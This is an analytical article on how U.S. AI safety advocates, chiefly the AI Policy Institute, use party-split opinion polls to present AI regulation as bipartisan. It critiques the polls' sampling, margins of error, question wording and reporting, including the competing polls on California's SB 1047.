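# Bipartisan polling as a messaging strategy for AI safety policy in the United States

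## What the practice is and why its users want AI safety kept out of party politics

Several groups in the United States that want stricter rules for advanced artificial intelligence run opinion polls, publish the results separately for Democrats and Republicans, and take them to journalists and lawmakers. They want to show that voters in both parties back such rules, so that a politician from either side can support them at little risk. "AI safety" here means protection against the gravest harms that the most capable AI systems might cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a non-profit that also campaigns for AI rules, specialises in this kind of polling.

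A typical result dates from late June 2024, when AIPI surveyed 1,040 Americans about two ways of developing AI. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach", which meant holding back any AI tools that terrorists or hostile foreign powers might turn against the United States. The alternative was to go as fast as possible and be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The stated margin of error was plus or minus 3.4 points. Pollsters call this format a forced choice. Respondents must pick one of two described policies, though they can usually answer "not sure" instead.

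A poll's topline is the table of answers for the whole sample, with the exact wording of each question. A crosstab splits the same answers by group, such as party, age or past vote. AIPI's toplines also include the party split, in columns headed D, R and I (Democrats, Republicans and independents) beside the total for each answer. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) still uses this layout. The party gap is the difference in percentage points between the D and R figures for one answer. The gap was zero for the careful approach, but in the same 2024 survey 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to outlaw the export of powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China, a gap of 14 points.

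### What "bipartisan support" can mean

People use the phrase for three different findings. One is a bipartisan majority, where more than half of each party's voters choose the same answer, however far apart the two shares are. For example, the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 press release, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, reports that 73% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans agreed that broadcasters should have to disclose that a political advertisement was made with AI, a gap of 20 points.

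A small gap between the parties is different from majority support in each. In the same release, 84% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans backed a law requiring the leading AI laboratories to protect their models against theft, so that proposal had both. But the gap would also be small if only 40% of each party backed a law, and it can be wide even when most people in both parties do.

The phrase can also suggest that voters in both parties give the issue equal priority, which neither of the other measures can establish. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A voter may support AI testing in a survey but vote based only on grocery prices.

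A poll from autumn 2026 shows how opinion can be bipartisan in one sense but not another. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans surveyed by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research thought AI was developing too quickly. That is a majority of both parties, with a 22-point gap between them. Similar shares of both parties also wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. But that question ranked goals only within AI policy, so it could not show whether AI matters to these voters as much as health care does.

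### AIPI and its network

Daniel Colson, who had earlier co-founded a financial technology company called Reserve, launched AIPI in August 2023 with a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters. Party figures were there from the start: 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The launch announcement, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, is unusually frank about purpose. Its authors wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that AIPI would be one. Its mission included channelling how Americans feel about AI in order to "pressure lawmakers to take action". (The same document puts the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83% in the headline and 86% in the list of findings, which is a fair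 argument for reading toplines instead of press releases.)

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) now describes itself more mildly, as an independent research organisation that advances public understanding of powerful AI. An organisation fitting either description could poll honestly, but AIPI had already decided what policy it wanted by the time it published its first poll, and that matters to anyone using its numbers.

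The AI Policy Institute gets most of its money from people who share its concern about AI. In a 2026 appeal on the donation platform Manifund, it gave a base budget of $3.87 million for the year, compared with the $1.12 million it spent in 2025. About a quarter of the budget goes to polling, research and events, and more than half to core staff. In the twelve months before the appeal, it received gifts from individuals and grants of $200,000 and $1.435 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy that supports work on risks to humanity's long-term survival.

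AIPI is a 501(c)(3) charity, which may do only limited lobbying, so Colson also runs a sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, a 501(c)(4) that may lobby freely. Jeffrey Starr, chief operating officer of both, described the network's work in a 2025 fundraising page, *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*. He wrote that staff had held more than two dozen private events in a year, mostly dinners, with key members of Congress, and that about half of their engagements were with each party. All of the network's reported revenue came from individual donors. Starr listed "rapid partisan polarization that freezes our bipartisan strategy" among the likely causes of failure.

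The Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for Family Studies and others publish similar polls. By July 2026 such polls were familiar enough for the conservative Washington Examiner to report one under the plain headline *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

### From a poll to a lawmaker's vote

The reasoning starts from the assumption that politicians follow voters. The AI Policy Institute argued in 2023 that policymakers, as political actors, have an incentive to support slowing down and regulating AI because a strong majority wants this.

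But a lawmaker has to know what voters think, and many lawmakers do not when an issue is new. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that many policymakers on both sides were "still hiding". He expected them to wait for polling after the November 2026 midterm elections before taking positions.

A national majority in a poll does little to reassure a Republican member of Congress who fears a primary challenge, since that majority might consist mostly of Democrats. Results broken down by party show how Republicans answered. Slingshot, the consultancy that managed AIPI's launch, offered AIPI's polls to reporters as exclusives. On a page advertising the work, *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*, it claimed that the coverage had "created a permission structure for policymakers" to push for regulation.

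AIPI conceded in its launch announcement that AI was less salient than other topics. If few people vote on AI, a poll can give lawmakers permission to support a safety bill by showing that doing so is politically safe, but it can't pressure them by showing that opposing the bill would hurt them politically.

The last part of the argument is that a safety rule backed by only one party lasts only until that party loses power. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a bill with support from one party usually stalls. If that party acts through the executive branch instead, the next president can undo what it did. Early in his second term, for example, President Trump rescinded President Biden's framework for governing AI, which an op-ed on ArcaMax considered a step backwards.

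### How an issue acquires a party

Partisan coding occurs when people come to associate a policy with one party and judge it by party loyalty. Advocates who fear it often borrow a distinction between two policy settings from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In a closed policy subsystem, a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups handles an issue in technical terms and changes policy in small steps. In the open arena of party politics, ideology drives decisions and policy can change abruptly. A crisis, a new moral framing in the media or a social movement can move an issue from one setting to the other.

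Gun control became a partisan issue. Until the late 1970s policymakers treated it mainly as a question of crime and public safety. Then, at the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention in Cincinnati, members shifted the organisation's focus from hunting and marksmanship to the right to bear arms. Republican states have since moved towards letting people carry guns without a permit, and Democratic states towards "red-flag" laws. Protecting the ozone layer, by contrast, remained a largely technical issue. Evidence of the damage was clear and immediate, and industry helped to work out a remedy.

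AI safety advocates want their issue to win support from both parties, as ozone protection did. They fear it will polarize as gun policy did, and above all that opposing safety rules will become part of one party's identity. The analogy is imperfect. Large numbers in both parties agree on some gun measures, such as keeping weapons from people under domestic-violence restraining orders, so polarization would not necessarily block every AI rule. A universal message also does not guarantee bipartisan support. Climate campaigners had one, but their remedies threatened particular industries and resembled what the left already wanted.

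The most direct evidence on AI itself comes from state legislatures. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey with four case studies of state lawmaking. In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices (about 2%) in 44 states replied. The survey's percentages are rough because so few responded and Republicans were somewhat over-represented.

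The parties hardly differed on general questions. About 96% of the legislators supported careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. The parties disagreed more about the form regulation should take, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal government rules.

The researchers identified four partisan triggers, meaning features of a debate that can set off party loyalty:

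- **Competing problem definitions.** In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial first spoke of racial bias and met resistance. They changed the subject to secrecy, dropped a requirement that the tools be shown to be free of bias, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.
- **Preferred policy tools.** Illinois legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later an amendment would have some employers report applicants' race to the state, and a block of Republicans voted against it.
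- **Stakeholder participation.** In Colorado in 2021, insurers lined up against civil rights and consumer groups over AI in insurance pricing, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A facial recognition bill the next year had six academics speaking for it and only two opposing witnesses, and it drew more Republican support.
- **Placement in a policy subsystem.** That second Colorado bill covered schools as well as police. It therefore did not land wholly in criminal justice, where the parties already had fixed positions. The researchers call this manoeuvre "subsystem shopping".

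The study includes only measures that became law, so it cannot show how often partisanship stops a bill from passing. It also covers only the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A separate survey of about 500 local elected officials was run in spring 2022, before that release, and repeated a year later. Democrats favoured regulation more consistently, but Republicans became more supportive of it between the two waves.

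The finding most relevant to polling is what Jacobson and colleagues call "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties support a rule but want opposite things next. Republicans may accept a light rule to prevent a heavier one, while Democrats may accept it as a first step towards a heavier one. "Careful management" resembles AIPI's "careful controlled approach", and people who agree on wording this general may still disagree when a bill is drafted.

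Voters do not yet clearly prefer either party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, Labow reported, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican edge in a New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026. Congress is more divided by party. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published in June 2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur classified 256 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans appeared generally positive towards AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats appeared generally critical. Mathur called the method subjective, and a member can like AI and still want it tested, but this is roughly the partisan split that the polling is meant to prevent.

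### Objections to the strategy

Some critics think that issues polarize once they become prominent, whatever advocates do, and that it is therefore sensible to legislate early and quietly. Leicht makes a version of this case in *Seductive Salience*, arguing that politicians attach a prominent AI issue to existing fights, such as those over corporate power or the cost of living, and that the resulting policy depends on the public mood and hardly at all on its technical merits. That may be good enough for stopping a bill, but Leicht thinks it is bad for rules that need precision, such as those on frontier safety, and would rather have experts from industry and the safety side settle them out of public view.

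Leicht considers two objections. The first is that AI companies will spend heavily against any regulation, so advocates can only counter them by drawing public attention. Leicht grants that this is a rational response and urges companies to compromise before they provoke it. The second is that quiet lawmaking excludes the public. Leicht admits to being troubled by this, but answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge their record afterwards.

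There is also some evidence against the premise. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries with competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but they also made people less willing to mobilise and reduced support for the more extreme petitions. It is unclear whether stories about losing control of AI would have the same effects. AI also may not remain a low-profile issue for long. In AIPI's June 2026 toplines, 75% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans expected it to become a more important political issue.

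Leicht's argument exposes a tension in the AI Policy Institute's plan to raise voters' awareness through the media and show politicians what voters want. Raising awareness makes the issue more salient, which on Leicht's account leads the parties to get involved.

Other critics come from inside the AI safety movement and doubt that the benefits of bipartisanship outweigh its drawbacks. They argue that one committed party would put safety in its platform and enact it after taking power, whereas lukewarm support in two parties may never produce a law. Some would ally with the left in particular, because it already distrusts the companies building AI. Those who disagree answer that support from half the country can make a movement feel important but is too little to pass the laws it wants. They add that many critics of AI on the left consider the technology a scam, which conflicts with a campaign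 based on its power. Much of the disagreement depends on how soon people expect dangerous systems. Republicans hold the presidency until January 2029, so anyone who expects such systems before then cannot wait for a Democratic president.

Some on the right complain that the safety campaign is itself partisan. Blaze Media's *Progressives tend to be tech optimists, but conservatives are wary* cited an early AIPI poll in which 55% of voters preferred a bipartisan approach to regulation, but presented the results as evidence of an emerging division. It described Republicans as more sceptical of AI's effects on society, and Democrats as more optimistic yet keener to regulate. The article dismissed a "fearmongering crowd" whose remedy was "regulatory capture", meaning rules that let a favoured few control the technology. The word "safety" has also become somewhat partisan. Jacobson and colleagues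 note that Vice President Vance said at the 2025 Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The federal AI Safety Institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

AIPI can answer the claim that conservative voters do not want safety rules by pointing to its poll results among Republicans, who support some measures, such as export bans and protection against theft, at least as much as Democrats do. These results do not address the Blaze's worry about who would control AI once the rules were in place.

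## How a poll by party is made, and what AIPI's June 2026 figures show

On June 10 and 11, 2026, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters 35 questions, most of them about AI. It published the results that month in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which has a section headed "Partisan differences are negligible". AIPI also released the toplines and crosstabs, which show that majorities of both parties support most of the safety rules in the poll. But some of the party gaps are wider than AIPI says, and their size depends a good deal on how AIPI worded the question.

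### Finding and weighting the respondents

AIPI recruited its respondents through Cint Exchange, a platform that provides access to many survey companies' panels, so the sample may come from more than one panel. These are opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. Pollsters build probability-based panels by selecting people at random, for instance from a list of home addresses, instead of accepting volunteers.

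People who sign up for surveys differ from the electorate, and pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others until the sample matches known totals. AIPI weighted on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) give the raw number of people in each group as well as the weighted percentages, so the size of the corrections is visible. Only 55 respondents were Hispanic, about 5% of the sample, and the weights raised them to 11%. Black respondents went the other way, from 18% to 11%. About 18% of the sample had not voted in 2024, and the weights cut that group to 5%. (AIPI does not explain how it decided who was a likely voter, and the toplines contain no question about voting in future.)

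These targets are ordinary. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists almost the same ones, plus region, for a probability-based panel. Weighting cannot correct for people who answer without reading, so AIPI included attention checks, questions that anyone paying attention should get right, and gave less weight to people who failed them. How well this works is uncertain. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports a test of such checks and two other screening methods on 11,114 respondents, who came originally from another Cint marketplace. One of the methods, matching people to voter files, made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents.

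Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at Pew Research Center, says in the center's *Q&A* that bogus respondents tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve". She adds that opt-in polls can come close to probability-based ones in measuring what all adults think about a topic, but have produced erroneous data on young adults. So AIPI's totals deserve more trust than its age figures, which show concern about AI rising from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over.

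Careless answers would also tend to shrink the party gap, since people who click without reading will give similar answers whichever party they ticked. If a fifth of each party answered this way, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.

The AI Policy Institute defends its panel by citing a validation study from 2023. It paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording and target population, and reports that the results "tracked closely", but gives no figures. YouGov had already run the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* (2023), a survey of 1,118 voters. A close match would offer some reassurance about the panel, though YouGov's own panel is also opt-in. It would not show how the wording affected the answers, because both pollsters used the same wording.

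### The main results

The table uses the AI Policy Institute's toplines to show the share of all voters, Democrats and Republicans who backed each measure. "Over" marks a forced choice between two policies. "D+5" means support was 5 points higher among Democrats.

| Measure | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | 86% | 88% | 83% | D+5 |
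| Congress should address the risk of losing control | 84% | 87% | 82% | D+5 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% | 84% | 83% | D+1 |
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% | D+5 |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Protection for AI whistleblowers | 69% | 68% | 70% | R+2 |
| Drug-style safety review over light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% | D+12 |
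| Required review over voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% | D+8 |
| Formal review by executive order | 65% | 64% | 66% | R+2 |
| Export controls on AI | 64% | 61% | 72% | R+11 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | D+17 |
| Government-led over company-led standards | 62% | 67% | 61% | D+6 |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% | R+9 |
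| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 55% | 49% | D+6 |

AIPI asked 22 questions about what policy or goal people preferred, not counting one about state laws. On 19 of them, more than half of each party gave the same answer. The exceptions were two questions about local data centers and one about shared international standards, which 49% of Republicans supported and 33% opposed.

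### How big a gap the survey can detect

A margin of error describes how far a result might stray from the truth through the luck of who happened to be in the sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin on a result near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

which for 1,007 people comes to 3.1 percentage points. AIPI reports 4.2. The difference is the price of weighting, because a sample in which some people count double and others hardly at all holds less information than its size suggests. Pollsters express this as a design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance. Since the margin grows with the square root of the variance, AIPI's design effect is (4.2 / 3.09)², or about 1.85. Its 1,007 respondents are worth about 544 chosen by simple random sampling.

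That is fairly typical. YouGov's *Policy Support*, a January 2026 survey of 1,131 people, reports a standard deviation of 0.951 for its weights. When weights average one, the usual approximation for the design effect is one plus the square of that number, or 1.90. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used a probability-based panel, reports a design effect of 1.67.

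AIPI gives no margin for each party, but it is easy to estimate one by assuming that the design effect of 1.85 holds within the parties as well. For the 362 Democrats, the margin near 50% is then

1.96 × √(1.85 × 0.25 / 362) ≈ 7.0 points

and for the 339 Republicans it is 7.2. The gap between them inherits the error of both:

√(7.0² + 7.2²) ≈ 10 points

Margins shrink as results move away from 50%, so for items near 85% the margin on the gap is about 7 points.

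The observed 5-point gap on the off switch is therefore compatible with anything from a 2-point Republican lead to a 12-point Democratic one. On pre-release testing, where the parties tied at 72%, the true gap could be about 9 points in either direction. "Negligible" can only mean that AIPI did not detect a difference on these items, since it has not shown that the difference is small. To measure the gap between the parties to within 3 points when support is near 50%, it would need nearly 4,000 respondents from each party. Finding similar small gaps on several questions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same people answered every question. If AIPI happened to draw Republicans who were unusually keen on regulation, that would affect all the results.

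Sampling error is much less likely to overturn the majorities than the gaps between the parties. The 77% of Republicans who chose mandatory standards is far above half, even with a margin of error of about 6 points. Only three of the majorities in the table are close enough to 50% for sampling error to matter: the 56% of Democrats for national security testing, the 56% of Republicans for a temporary ban, and the 55% of Democrats for international standards.

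All of these calculations assume a random sample, but AIPI's respondents came from a panel that people chose to join. No formula captures the error this causes.

### Checking the report against its toplines

The AI Policy Institute writes that the widest partisan gap in the study is 11 points, on export controls, and the AI Policy Institute repeats this in the web version. Five questions in the toplines have wider gaps:

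- 17 points on a temporary ban over no regulation (73% of Democrats, 56% of Republicans)
- 15 points on banning local data centers when the alternative is data centers with AI guardrails (44% and 29%)
- 14 points on banning them when the alternative is data centers with no AI-specific rules (63% and 49%)
- 12 points on drug-style review (76% and 64%)
- 12 points on whether government should focus on safety review or on "AI opportunity" (74% and 62% for safety review).

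On the assumptions above, all five gaps exceed their margins of error, which run from 9 to 10 points. The 11-point gap on export controls also narrowly exceeds its margin. With this many questions, chance alone might push one gap past its margin, but it is very unlikely to push six.

AIPI's chart of party gaps covers 15 measures but none of those five. The chart's title limits it to "flagship items", but the sentence about the widest gap refers to the whole study. The figures of 63% and 49% on data centers appear four pages earlier in the same report.

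A second headline reads "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%". All eight measures in the chart below it do, but AIPI also tested measures that did not. Republican support was 64% for drug-style review, 62% for required review, 62% for focusing on safety review, 61% for government-led standards and 49% for coordinating with allies. The 61% and 49% figures are in AIPI's chart on the previous page.

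These errors all make the parties look more united, or Republicans more enthusiastic, than they were. They do not overturn the basic finding, since a majority of Republicans still supports four of those five measures. But the difference might matter to a Republican lawmaker, because required review is more contested than an off switch, and 24% of Republicans preferred to keep review voluntary.

The American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys* advises journalists to look for polls from sources that disclose their questions, results and methods and have no stake in the outcome. AIPI does well on disclosure, which makes it possible to find its mistakes, but it clearly has a stake in the outcome.

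### Two questions about formal review

AIPI asked about a formal safety review twice, and the parties lined up differently each time.

In one version, respondents read that some White House officials were considering an executive order to create "a more formal safety review process". They saw an argument on each side and said whether they supported the idea. Support was nearly equal among Democrats (64%) and Republicans (66%). In the other version, respondents read that some officials had suggested a review like the one new drugs go through. They chose between such a review and light-touch oversight, under which companies would mostly test their own models. Republican support for the review was almost the same, at 64%, but Democratic support was 76%.

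One possible reason is a party cue. Donald Trump was president in June 2026, and 94% of the Democrats in this sample disapproved of his performance. Some may have been less willing to support a policy because it came from his officials. The responses on national security testing also fit this explanation. Only 56% of Democrats supported the testing work the federal government was already doing with AI companies, compared with 72% for a testing bill in Congress.

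In another question, AIPI told respondents that some "leaders in the executive branch" wanted to concentrate on helping American companies innovate, while some officials had more recently become worried about security risks. Here 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose safety review, so mentioning the administration does not reliably pull Democrats away from it. This counterexample is imperfect because the wording puts administration officials on both sides, so a Democrat reacting against Trump could have chosen either answer.

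The question format may matter more than the cue. AIPI posed seven forced choices about how strictly to regulate AI models, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to pick the stricter option in all seven. In the eight questions that asked for support or opposition, support was higher among Republicans on five, higher among Democrats on two, and tied on one. Many of the forced choices offered trust in AI companies as the alternative, which may repel Democrats. In the support-or-oppose questions, the opposing argument was often the risk of government control. But the topics also differed between the two formats, and export controls would probably appeal to Republicans however AIPI asked about them.

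Reporters picked the drug-review version. A USA TODAY story, published in the Miami Herald as *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, reported 68% support overall, with 76% among Democrats and 64% among Republicans. The radio station 720 The Voice led with the same 68% in *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). The White House version had lower total support but would have been better evidence of agreement between the parties. The Miami Herald story also says that 68% "would support" a formal review, without mentioning that they chose it over leaving most of the testing to companies.

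### Agreeing with statements and choosing between policies

The highest figures in the survey come from three questions with a different format, which asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown, out of politeness or to save effort, and call this agreement bias or acquiescence. Bogus respondents, who tend to give positive answers, would add to it.

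One statement, which drew 84% agreement, said that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful and that Congress should deal with it. It asks for one answer to two claims. Respondents who doubt that the risk is serious cannot say so while agreeing with the part about Congress, and those who have never thought about the risk are told that it exists. This makes the question leading, although the AI Policy Institute describes its survey as free of "advocacy-push items". The statement also mentions no cost or opponent.

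AIPI acknowledges that it specified no mechanism for the off switch, and its report lists several, from controls on specialised chips to cutting a data center's power. Voters who agree that there should be an off switch have not said who should control it or what companies should have to build.

All three statements scored between 82% and 86%. The eight questions that gave an argument for and against a policy scored between 55% and 71%. Some of that difference must come from the policies themselves, since an off switch is easier to like than an international agreement. AIPI could have isolated the effect of the format by showing half the sample an opposite statement, such as that fears of losing control are exaggerated and Congress should leave the matter alone. If many people agreed with that too, agreement bias would be large.

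A forced choice avoids people's tendency to agree with a statement, but the result then depends on the alternative. In AIPI's polling, 57% of voters wanted to ban new data centers from their community when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when it was data centers with guardrails. Support for the ban fell by 19 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans, so the gap between the parties barely changed.

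The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes the drop as a move from majority opposition to "majority support". But in the question that produced the 38%, only 47% chose data centers with guardrails. The majority came from a separate question, in which 73% chose data centers with guardrails over the only alternative, data centers without rules. The guardrails also included job protections such as retraining, so it is unclear how much of their appeal was due to safety.

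The effect is even larger for AI models. A temporary ban on more powerful systems beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory standards by 66% to 21%. AIPI reads the support for a ban as mostly a rejection of having no rules, which seems right. The same reasoning applies to the figure AIPI favours, the 78% who preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. That 78% must include people who would rather have a ban, and others who want some regulation but much lighter than mandatory standards.

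AIPI says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the 78% question does not seem to fit that description. Respondents read that mandatory standards would help to stop AI from creating bioweapons and evading human control, but nothing about the standards' possible drawbacks. The result is at least consistent across AIPI's own polls. Voters offered the same two alternatives earlier in 2026 chose guardrails by 81% to 6% in states with competitive Senate races, according to AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, and by 81% to 8% in toss-up House districts. The choice between required and voluntary review is closer to what Washington was debating in June 2026, days after Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit models voluntarily. Required review won by a smaller but still wide margin, 65% to 22%.

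AIPI reports in its methodology section that it tested several topics in more than one wording "using split-sample experiments". In such an experiment, the pollster divides respondents at random and shows each group a different version, so any difference in the answers beyond sampling error comes from the wording. Each version should then have roughly half the sample, but AIPI's crosstabs list between 1,005 and 1,007 respondents for every policy question. Nearly everyone answered both questions on formal review and all three on data centers. AIPI may have split the sample in a way the tables do not show, such as by changing the order of the options. If it did not, people who had already chosen a safety review may have stayed consistent when a similar question came up, and the eight wordings that AIPI presents as a test of robustness are not eight independent tests.

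## How wording changes the result, and whether other pollsters find the same agreement

In 2024, supporters and opponents of a California AI safety bill both polled the state's voters, which provided a harder test of wording. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training an AI model to adopt a plan for preventing catastrophic harm. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers who ignored the plan and whose models then caused harm. Support among Californians ranged from 28% to 77% across the polls.

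### Two descriptions of one bill

AIPI polled on SB 1047 three times that summer. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), a July 9 poll of 1,000 Californians, found 59% in favour and 20% against. Support was 71% among Democrats and 44% among Republicans, so the majority was not bipartisan, though more Republicans backed the bill than opposed it. In the accompanying release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, Daniel Colson nevertheless said that voters "from across the political spectrum" overwhelmingly backed policy to ensure AI safety.

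Support then rose to 65% in early August, with 72% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in favour, according to AIPI's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*. Later that month AIPI reported 70%, as Garrison Lovely noted in The American Prospect. The rise between July and early August could be chance, since the margin of error on that change is about 7 points.

The California Chamber of Commerce's poll found that only 28% of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it (Rosenblatt 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). Interviews began on August 9, four days after AIPI's early August poll ended, and chance cannot explain the difference between the two polls' results.

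In its main July question, AIPI told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. It then gave the supporters' argument about cyber attacks and biological weapons, followed by the opponents' argument about red tape and companies leaving the state. It also described the opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents less sympathetic. The question did not mention the new state office that would enforce the rules. When AIPI asked about that office separately, only 36% of Republicans wanted it, the lowest Republican support for any part of the bill.

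The Chamber's question opened with the new agency. Respondents read that small startups could have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to take jobs elsewhere. The question gave no argument for the bill and did not mention safety tests, catastrophic harm or the $100 million threshold, which would have spared almost any small startup. Just before this, respondents had read in another question that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told The American Prospect that the Chamber's question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

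That seems fair, but the Chamber's result is still a rough guide to how voters might respond if they heard only the case against the bill, and even then fewer than half opposed it.

The bill's backers had their own polls. The 77% came from a California survey in May, commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill. Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, publicised a national figure in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The question, printed in the group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), described a requirement few people would object to. It said that companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards" if tests showed that a system could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons.

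### A question written by both sides

In September 2024 Colson wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *SB 1047 our side of the story* called this an adversarial collaboration, meaning a study designed jointly by people who disagree. In a later Lawfare interview, Ball praised the bill's idea of transparency about companies' safety plans, but he does not seem to have published his own account of the poll. The results come from AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

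The joint wording mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. Its argument against the bill was also stronger than a complaint about red tape: the bill could harm open-source AI, which other developers can use and modify, and so concentrate power in a few companies. Among 1,018 likely California voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

Two further questions asked which side people agreed with more, first after fuller arguments and then after lists of prominent supporters and critics.

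| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the bill, after brief arguments | 62% | 68% | 53% | D+15 |
| Agrees more with supporters, after fuller arguments | 54% | 61% | 46% | D+15 |
| Agrees more with supporters, after named endorsers | 48% | 50% | 47% | D+3 |

The best evidence that Californians leaned towards the bill is that the supporters' side led every time, in both parties, on wording that a critic had helped to write. How far they leaned is less clear, because the release's headline ratio of 2.5 supporters to each opponent comes from the first question, and by the third it had fallen to about 1.5. Some of that drop may be due to the switch from asking about the bill to asking about arguments, but it also suggests that some of the support was weak.

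The Republican majority is even less certain. The margin of error is 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for Republicans alone, so 53% is not clearly more than half. On the other two questions, only a plurality of Republicans took the supporters' side.

Naming supporters and critics of the bill almost closed the party gap, mainly because Democrats became less supportive. The supporters included Elon Musk, and the critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House Speaker. Some Democrats may have followed Pelosi. If so, the gap was small because the list was unusual, and a list with Republicans on one side and Democrats on the other could have produced a large gap.

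Wording also affected who people thought should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said AI policy was best handled federally and 25% preferred the state. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. These answers are compatible, since someone may prefer a national law but accept a state law if there isn't one. Still, each side could quote its own figure as proof of what Californians wanted.

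### What surveys outside the safety campaign find

Surveys by universities and other organisations that do not campaign for AI safety rules show the parties closest together on whether AI is dangerous. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin-Madison through an online panel in October 2025. Some 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society. (Their summary says that 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats saw it as at least somewhat beneficial, but their table gives about 76% for both. That mistake makes the parties look further apart than they were.)

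The Wisconsin survey had no question about regulation, and other surveys show a wider partisan gap on that subject. In an April 2025 poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the government should strictly regulate AI (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). Eichen and colleagues describe the poll as nationally representative. The university's next poll, in July, used 1,000 people whom YouGov had matched to the make-up of the population, a way of correcting an opt-in sample.

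They conclude that the parties are "of one mind", partly because party had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology, age, education and other characteristics. But ideology overlaps so much with party that controlling for it could hide a party difference. A Republican lawmaker needs to know what Republican voters think, and 54% of them agreed, 12 points below the share of Democrats who did.

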